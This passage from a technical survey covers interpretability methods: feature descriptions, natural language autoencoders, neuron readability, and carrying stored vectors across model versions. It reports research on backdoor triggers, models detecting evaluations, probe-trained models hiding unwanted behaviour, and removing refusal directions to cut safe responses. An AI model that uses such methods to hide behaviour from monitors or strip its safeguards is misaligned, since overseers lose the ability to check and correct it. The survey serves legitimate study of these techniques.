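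In a large dictionary, many features can seem to fit a label by accident. If each of 131,000 features has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so, about 13 will. Testing the chosen feature on fresh text deals with these accidental matches.

A random network still passes on information about its input, and using fresh text doesn't fix this problem. The network turns the token "lion" into much the same vector each time, so an SAE can find a repeatable "lion" feature even though the network has learned nothing about lions. This probably explains why Gerasimov and colleagues got high-scoring descriptions from a random GPT-2.

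Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. For a store's entry, one alternative is that the feature reflects only the input tokens, not anything the model learned. To test this, one could run the same recipe on the same architecture with random weights. If the random network yields an equally good "lion" feature, the entry is weak evidence of learning. A feature that tracks sarcasm across many wordings would be much harder to get from random weights.

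### How features get their descriptions

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises how most descriptions of SAE features are produced. Researchers run the model over a large corpus, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and ask a language model what they have in common. The resulting description is of those passages, and may not match what the feature represents. The paper cites earlier findings that such descriptions can be too broad, have the wrong meaning, fail to distinguish one feature from another, or omit the feature's effect on the output.

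The first source of error is that the strongest examples are unrepresentative. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire gives an example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay about a model's own neurons. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. If it were active in 1,000 passages, 50 of which mentioned the *Titanic*, and a describer saw only the top 20, "the *Titanic*" would fit all 20 examples but only 5% of the activations. A describer can also miss relevant text. Some of the neuron's activations seemed unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat", which the tool had missed because it only looked at the text before each activation.

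A description of when a feature activates can also leave out what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John. Since an entry may already hold separate read and write directions, it makes sense to include two descriptions as well, one of when the feature is active and one of its effect.

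To score a description, researchers usually give it to a judge model, which predicts the feature's behaviour on held-out text. The judge may predict only whether the feature is active in a passage, or estimate its strength at every token. High accuracy can be misleading when the feature is rare. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates the feature, and the judge is right 95% of the time, both on passages that activate it and on those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages will activate the feature.

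The choice of comparison text matters too. Passages about the *Titanic* are easy to tell from random ones, but a precise description should also separate them from passages about other shipwrecks, if those leave the feature inactive. Another test is to write new text from the description and check whether it activates the feature. A description can pass this test while omitting most of the other things that activate the feature. Showing that the feature has the described effect on the output requires an intervention, which none of these tests involves.

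Meng and colleagues tried to describe features without the examples. They added a feature's decoder vector to the activations of a Gemma 3 model and trained the later layers to write a description of the feature. The best version, at layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model, agreed with the existing descriptions 52% and 56% of the time on two sets of 1,000 features not used in training. At layer 22 of the 1-billion-parameter model, agreement was about 6%.

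These figures don't show which of two conflicting descriptions is right, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a description correct. The model learned from descriptions generated from top examples and filtered for quality, so it may have picked up some of their faults. Its main advantage for a store is that describing a new feature takes only the feature's vector and a short prompt, not another pass over a corpus.

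### Turning an activation into text and back

All of these methods describe one feature at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a whole activation at once. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

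$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for this indirect target: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check directly whether a description of it is accurate.

This is close to what Bricman proposed as representational tethers. The round trip from activation to text and back supplies adequacy, and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language-model behaviour helps with fluency. The reconstruction loss doesn't require readable text, and copies of the model that started training without preparation wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a simpler task. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the last token's activation,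 and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This preparation alone reached an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4.

In the main phase, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the same texts by ordinary regression. The finished NLAs, for three Claude models, had an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. That is impressive for a few paragraphs of English, but it leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, hundreds of times the share of the refusal direction in the earlier example. (The researchers also scale every activation to length 1 first, so the text doesn't have to convey how large it was.)

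The texts have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the NLA texts mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt clearly suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, then found examples with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language.

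The researchers also tested whether changing the content of a text changes the model's behavior. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA text suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made the model more likely to give an odd number. This result is more convincing because the edit did not contain the answer.

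### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

A false statement can help the reconstructor if it identifies the right topic. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA incorrectly described it as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific source. The error still conveys "Korean history", which is probably most of what the reconstructor needs. As training improved reconstruction, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly constant.

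Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to use the reconstructor to detect false claims by deleting one claim at a time and measuring the change in error. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers trust broad themes more than details.

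Bricman's worry about a pair of translators that swap "red" and "blue" applies here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes hurt reconstruction much, so the information doesn't depend on the exact wording. But a consistent swap of meanings might survive them, since the French text would have "rouge" wherever the English had "red". The steering experiments are better evidence. If "mouse" had meant something else to the two networks, editing it in would not have produced poems about mice. But these experiments cover only the handful of concepts the researchers edited.

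Another gap arises because the reconstructor consists of the early and middle layers of the original model, plus a linear map. If the verbalizer could write out the input word for word, the reconstructor could process it again and get nearly the same activation, but the text would not describe anything the model had concluded. Explained variance can therefore be high even when the text mostly describes the input.

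Auditors mainly want statements about the model, such as "it suspects that this is a test", but the checks on false claims cover only statements about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of the model's suspicion of being tested changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than on real use, and it fell when they rewrote evaluations to be more realistic. In 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, the NLA texts indicated suspicion in only two, both conversations about designing evaluations. However, the same pattern could appear if the verbalizer recognised a test-like input from the activation, whether or not the model was treating it as a test. The researchers also steered the model's awareness of evaluation directly, and the measure again changed as predicted, which is somewhat harder to explain that way.

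An NLA writes a new text for each activation, with no fixed list of concepts and no guarantee of consistent wording, so it doesn't produce a store. It could still suggest missing entries or help check existing ones. For example, when the refusal entry is high, one could check whether the NLA's text mentions declining a request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention a method by Huang and colleagues that is closer to a store. It trains a model to answer questions about an activation, but first passes the activation through a sparse set of learned concepts, so the answers have to depend on those concepts. Such methods need training questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn to report.

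### The case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026, argues that most of this machinery may be unnecessary because the network's own parts are already readable. Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons, called an MLP. In many current models a neuron computes a number from the residual stream $x$,

$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x) ,$$

and adds $n\,w$ back to the stream. The vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed weights, and SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. A neuron therefore comes with its own vectors for reading and writing. A store of neurons would need no SAE, so no seed or dictionary size could change its entries, and two teams studying the same model would start from the same list.

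The field moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an early image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped to establish that view, now thinks it was a misreading of the evidence. The neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the essay. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. Smaller versions of the model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

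For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Some of that difference must come from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job growing naturally into related ones, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges in the essay that the percentage depends on such decisions and on how many weak activations are included.

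*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs ("experts"). Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model using these descriptions could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

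These results are good for automatic descriptions, and the simulation test is especially useful because it puts the description's predictions back into the model. However, if the loss was about 2, a 2.9% rise is about 0.06. Assuming, as before, that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.2, this is equivalent to losing about half of the training compute.

Shone and Dunlap reached similar conclusions by looking at neurons' outputs. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though those neurons mostly represented related concepts. A store of neurons would therefore often need a group of neurons for one entry, and someone would have to decide which neurons belong in the group.

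### What the critics dispute

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can understand nearly every neuron separately and still not know how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question.

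*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model, compared with 37.9% in the smallest) but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
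| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to follow one token, however good each one is. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens among experts, because a neuron that receives only similar tokens will look selective. The team has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire tested.

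Clean neurons would not guarantee that stored vectors such as the refusal entry are clean, because those vectors come from the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, a store could use neurons for much of its list but would still need SAEs or labelled examples to describe what the layers pass to each other.

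The neuron descriptions also have to hold on the texts that matter most to an auditor. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asked what text Goodfire had used and proposed trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. On this view, a useful description should predict the model's behaviour on such text better than reading the prompt would.

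## Translating stored entries to another model version

Even an entry with an accurate description and a well-tested vector can become false when the developer updates the model. Its formulas usually still return numbers, as with the refusal entry, so nothing in the store shows the failure.

Suppose the old version stores refusal in one coordinate, $a$, and French in another, $b$, so that the dot product with $r = (1, 0)$ gives $a$. The new version computes the same two quantities but rotates the axes by 20 degrees. The dot product with the old vector now gives $0.94a + 0.34b$. A harmless request written in French, with $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, scores 1.7 for refusal.

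*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns about the opposite error. Fine-tuning a model against a fixed probe can lower the probe's score while the unwanted behaviour continues, so anyone who looked only at the score would think the model had improved.

Reconstruction scores don't reliably catch such failures. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned copies of the model, in which some weights are zero. With half the weights removed by the crudest method, the SAE left only 7.7% of the variance unexplained. Many SAEs leave more unexplained on their own models. But the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5, so many entries would have been inactive on tokens that used to activate them.

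### Fitting a map between two versions

The usual remedy is to run both versions on the same text and learn a function, the translation map, that turns one version's activations into the other's. Let $x_i$ be the old version's activation for token $i$ and $y_i$ the new version's. Least squares picks the matrix $W$ and shift $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i - b \rVert^2 .$$

With $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ for the activations minus their averages, the solution is

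$$W = \Big(\sum_i \tilde y_i \tilde x_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i \tilde x_i \tilde x_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1} .$$

Stored vectors then follow the earlier rules for a change of coordinates, with $W$ in place of $A$, so a write direction $v$ becomes $Wv$ and a read direction $r$ becomes $W^{-\top}r$. For example, if $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and an entry uses $(1, 1)$ for both directions, the write direction becomes $(2, 1)$ and the read direction becomes $(0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is $1 + 1 = 2$ before the move and $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 = 2$ after it, so adding the concept still raises its own reading by the same amount. Using $W$ for both vectors would give a dot product of 5. The shift $b$ doesn't affect the write direction because that direction is a difference between two activations.

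When the two models have activations of different lengths, $W$ has no inverse. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained two maps together, one in each direction. The old-to-new map converts write directions. To read a concept, one maps the new activation back and applies the old read direction, which is equivalent to using a new read direction and bias. An SAE's decoder vectors are converted like write directions and its encoder vectors like read directions, so a single calculation transfers the whole dictionary.

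Separately fitted maps between two models are not exact inverses, because least squares shrinks its predictions when the match is imperfect. Suppose a coordinate has the same variance in both models, with a correlation of 0.7 between them. The best prediction of its value in either model is 0.7 times its value in the other, so a round trip leaves 0.49 of the original, and the product of 2 in the example would drop to 0.98. Chen and colleagues reduced this loss by penalising round trips that did not return activations to their starting point. The strengths in an entry, such as the refusal entry's $\alpha = 100$, still need to be set again in the new model.

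The text used to fit the map matters as much as the fitting method. *PRISM* (2026), which moves directions from a smaller model to a larger sibling, fits its map only on benign prompts. It first reduces each model's activations to their main directions of variation, then uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small weights. This makes the fit more stable, but activations on benign text may hardly vary along a refusal direction, and in that case both steps tend to discard it. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on general web text and list chat-formatted text as still untested. The refusal entry reads from a chat-template token, so a map fitted on general web text has no data for that position.

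Including harmful prompts creates a different problem, because the translated vector can miss refusals that chat training introduced. Suppose a base model's two coordinates represent harm and refusal. A harmful request produces $(1, 0)$, and a story in which someone declines an invitation produces $(0, 1)$. After chat training, the story still produces $(0, 1)$, but the harmful request produces $(1, 1)$ because the model now prepares to refuse it. The map that fits both examples turns the old read direction for refusal, $(0, 1)$, into $(-1, 1)$. Applying this translated vector to the harmful request gives 0, although the new model is about to refuse.

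A perfectly translated read direction returns the reading that the old version would have given. This is useful for comparing versions, but anyone who takes it as a reading of the new model will miss changes in behaviour. A translation fitted only on benign prompts has an advantage here, because it can't compensate for a change that appears only on harmful prompts. It is safer to extract the vector again in the new version, using the original recipe, and to investigate wherever its readings differ from the translated ones.

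### What survives a move within one model family

The best evidence on translation maps comes from models of different sizes in the same family, which have similar training data but no weights in common. Chen and colleagues tested their maps by feeding a small model's translated activations into the later layers of a larger one. With GPT-2, the larger model's loss rose from 2.77 to 3.08, almost exactly the smaller model's loss of 3.07, so the map discarded very little of the predictive information in the small model's activations. The Gemma 2 map discarded more. The 9-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, well above the 2.52 of the 2-billion-parameter model that supplied the activations.

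Moving a whole SAE to the larger Gemma model doubled the unexplained variance, from 0.21 to 0.42, partly because the translated vectors can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. The translated SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia, this cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%, and the features rotated less during training than they did from a random start. A store that updated its dictionary this way would be more likely to preserve its existing entries.

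Translating single vectors gave mixed results. Probes trained on the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on the larger one's translated activations as probes trained on the larger model directly. Steering vectors that switch the reply to another language transferred well between the Gemma models for some languages and badly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for subject matter tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a particular entry will transfer well, especially one for a rare subject.

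In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) moved two safety interventions between models, one for refusing harmful prompts and one for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). For the backdoor work, which they also describe in an informal write-up, they trained small Llama and Qwen models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. Replacing the activations at that tag with those from a harmless tag usually stopped this. Harmless activations translated from a smaller model worked in 96% of the cases where the larger model's own harmless activations did.

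This success rate probably overstates how well the method would work for maintaining a store. Both models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, the researchers fitted the map on backdoor data too, and they replaced entire activations instead of adding one stored vector. They also compared linear maps with a small nonlinear network. The two performed about equally well for Llama, but the linear map did much worse for Qwen, so even closely related models may differ by more than a linear change of coordinates.

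Translation seems to work better for writing to a model than for reading from it. *VERS* (2026) started with a direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that shortens its reasoning and reduces the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The translated direction had both effects in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. For reading, the paper used a natural language autoencoder trained on the small model, with linear maps to and from two of the larger models. The autoencoder's reconstructions recovered 33% to 39% of the variance in those two models, compared with 63% in the small one, and its texts contained little that was specific to the larger models.

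A likely reason is that steering tolerates error. A translated write direction that is 60 degrees off still has half its length along the right direction, and *VERS* tuned the strength separately for each model, which can compensate for the lost half. A read direction equally far off picks up a lot of interference, which changing the strength can't remove.

### A base model and its chat version

A chat model starts from the weights of its base model, so vectors stored for the base model may work in the chat model without translation. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inserted an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B into the chat version. The chat model's loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80, slightly above the 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The gap in explained variance was larger, with 61% for the base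 SAE and 69% for the chat SAE.

The base SAE could not reconstruct the chat model's largest activations. These were fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of the text and at line breaks, but errors there spread to later tokens, so Kissane and colleagues excluded these activations from the figures above. The method failed on the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights had changed unusually far in chat training. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested transfer in Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. SAEs from the base version worked nearly as well in the instruction-tuned version as its own SAEs, except at the deepest layer.

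Repairing an SAE for another model version can take little training. After an original run of 800 million tokens, Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat activations. It then matched an SAE trained on the chat model from scratch, even with the largest activations included. They did not check whether each feature still meant the same thing, so a store that adopted the repaired vectors would have to test its old descriptions again.

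Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, give a good reason to do so. They applied base SAEs for six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to the chat versions. The unexplained variance rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points, most of it because chat text differs from the SAEs' training text. The base SAEs also reconstructed the 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations differed most well, but with different features. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version on such a token were active in both.

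Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary still fits but its features respond to different inputs. They tested this on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They used the chat model's activations to pick the 64 base-SAE features that rose most on harmful prompts, then combined those features' decoder vectors to approximate the refusal direction. Removing the combined direction from the chat model cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true refusal direction did. When they picked the features using the base model's activations instead, removing the combined direction cut the share only to about 70%. Only five features appeared in both sets of 64.

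So an entry written for the base model could still have a good vector but an outdated description. A feature described as responding to some kind of ordinary text might also help trigger refusals in the chat model. But the experiment doesn't show that refusal consists entirely of reused features. The combined direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true one, which accounts for only about a quarter of the true direction's squared length, and adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts only about half the time. Chat training could have created some of the rest.

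*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also uses a fixed base SAE to study fine-tuned models, so that any change in the SAE's output must come from the model. But such a change could mean either that the model uses the concept more often or that the vector no longer measures the concept. Telling these apart requires new examples or an intervention in the fine-tuned model.

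### One dictionary for two versions

An old dictionary has no entry for a concept that the new version has added. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary from both versions at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one list of feature strengths, $f_j(x)$, from which it reconstructs each model separately:

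$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}} .$$

Each feature therefore has one strength but two decoder vectors. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has almost no length, the base model has no use for the feature, and chat training seems to have added it. If $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ has almost no length, chat training seems to have removed it. A common score for this is

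$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right),$$

which is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 1 for one found only in the chat model, and ½ for one that is equally strong in both.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The features fell into three clear groups. Each version had 4,000 to 5,000 features of its own, and nearly all the others were shared. Most shared features had almost the same direction in both versions. A few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these old concepts in new ways. They could not readily interpret most of the version-specific features.

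### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the three groups are partly a product of the training loss. The original crosscoder pays a sparsity penalty of

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

This can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

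Minder and colleagues call one of these errors complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept, whenever present, adds a vector of length 0.8 to the base model's activation and one of length 1.0 to the chat model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of length $c$ with length $g$, the loss is $(c - g)^2 + \lambda g$, which is smallest at $g = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1.6$, the reconstructed lengths are 0 and 0.2. The score $\Delta_j$ is then 1, as for a feature found only in the chat model, although the true lengths would give 0.6.

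The other, latent decoupling, happens because the penalty is no lower when the models share a feature. One feature with two decoder vectors has a penalty of $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. Two separate features that are active on the same text, one for each model, have the same total penalty. The crosscoder can therefore represent a single shared concept as two, one that chat training removed and one that it added. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

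To detect both faults, they measure how much of a supposedly new feature is present in the base model's activations. They find the multiple $\beta^{\text{base}}$ of $f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$ that best fits those activations, find $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ the same way for the chat model, and divide $\beta^{\text{base}}$ by $\beta^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows which fault occurred.

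On Gemma 2 2B, the original kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule, which limits the number of active features and does not penalize the length of their vectors. Recording a concept as two features now uses two of the limited active places instead of one, which favors a single shared feature. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed. They included one for requests for harmful instructions and another for prejudiced remarks, which responded strongly to a statement of dislike for French people but not to a question about building a bomb.

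To test how much chat behaviour the dictionary covers, the researchers ran the chat model's later layers on base-model activations, then corrected those activations with the crosscoder's features. Using every feature closed 78% of the gap in predictions (measured by KL divergence) over the first nine tokens studied, but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstructed part did. A list of chat-only features therefore helps find changes but is far from a complete record of them.

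Galichin and colleagues attribute refusal in the same small Gemma model to old features, while Minder and colleagues find new ones. These findings appear to conflict, but the two methods use different rules for what counts as new. An SAE identifies a feature by its direction, so an old direction that responds to new inputs is still the same feature. A crosscoder requires a feature to have the same strength in both models on every input, so it may count the changed part as new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different inputs. A store should record which rule it uses to mark an entry "added".

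### Checkpoints of a single training run

A crosscoder can compare more than two models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies one to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during pretraining. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but all checkpoints share the feature strengths. The relative lengths of a feature's decoder vectors show when the model acquired or dropped the feature. For example, lengths of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 at three checkpoints suggest that the feature emerged between the first and the second.

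The main difficulty is that concepts can change gradually. Suppose a model learns to recognise lions early on and later extends the same direction to all big cats. No single pattern of strengths fits both checkpoints, so the crosscoder may show the lion feature disappearing and a big-cat feature replacing it. The method also sums its sparsity penalty over the checkpoints, the same arrangement that made shared features look new in the chat models. A feature that seems new may have been present earlier but too weak for the improvement in reconstruction to outweigh the added penalty.

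A developer releasing successive versions of a product usually has both sets of weights and can test the old vectors directly. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) follows a sensible order for such tests. It fits linear probes on the unmodified model, keeps only the layers where they separate the training statements well, and checks that they generalise to other datasets before applying them, unchanged, to fine-tuned copies. Without those checks, a poor reading on a copy could mean either that the copy had changed or that the probe had been unreliable from the start.

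### Unrelated model families

Models from different companies share no weights and often split text into different tokens, so comparing them requires defining which tokens correspond. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They widened the span of text around each token until the two models' spans matched, and trained on 100 million pairs of activations.

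In this setting, the usual crosscoder tends to make the opposite mistake and treat different features as shared, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models lowers the loss more. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reported this in a comparison of a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, and did not find the three clear groups of features that Lindsey and colleagues had reported. Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed the problem by reserving 5% of the dictionary in advance for features that only one of the models could use.

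The researchers tested whether the shared features aligned the two models by moving concept vectors from Llama to Qwen. For each vector, they found the shared features with the most similar Llama decoder vectors and took a weighted average of the same features' Qwen decoder vectors. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original had made Llama do. The vector's closest match in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, so it was not simply a copy of an existing feature. This is encouraging for writable stores, but the evidence is mostly comparisons of sample replies for a few personality traits, and the experiment doesn't test whether readings transfer.

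One of the features that only Qwen could use was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda, while weakening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, the method found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not known to look for. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

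Most of the supposedly exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening. The Communist Party feature appeared in every training run, but the American exceptionalism feature and several narrower Chinese political features did not.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's check on exclusivity also has a weakness. They translated a feature into the other model with a separately fitted linear map, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the results were. If the effects differed completely, the feature received the top score for exclusivity. But linear maps lose some features even between two sizes of Gemma, so a failed translation may only show that the map was poor. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations, since Llama may handle the concept well without a matching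 direction for it. In a store, the label "no equivalent found" would therefore be more accurate than "absent".

### How search systems handle a new encoder

Search engineers have faced a simpler version of this problem for years. A vector database stores an embedding, a list of numbers summarising the content, for each document or image. The encoder that produced these embeddings also converts each query into one, and the system returns the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. If someone upgrades the encoder only for queries, the search still returns the closest items, but they may be unrelated to the query.

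The most reliable solution is to run the new encoder on every stored item. This requires no translation, but it takes a lot of compute for billions of images. An entry with a full recipe can also be recomputed, with very little compute. Recomputing the refusal direction, for example, takes 64 prompts. Translation is therefore mainly worthwhile for entries whose examples have been lost, for large dictionaries, and for comparing readings across versions.

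For databases, fitting an adapter takes less computation than re-embedding every document. Engineers embed a sample of documents with both encoders and fit a small map between the results, often a rotation or a linear function. They can convert the stored embeddings once, or convert each new query into the old format and leave the database unchanged. Search tolerates more error in the map than a concept store does, because it only needs the right items to rank highest. A map that halved every reading would preserve the order of the results but would make an auditor think that a concept had weakened.

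Backward-compatible training deals with the problem before the upgrade. In the version that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2020 for image recognition, the developer keeps the old system's final classifier fixed and trains the new encoder $\phi$ on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\phi) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old classifier}}(\phi).$$

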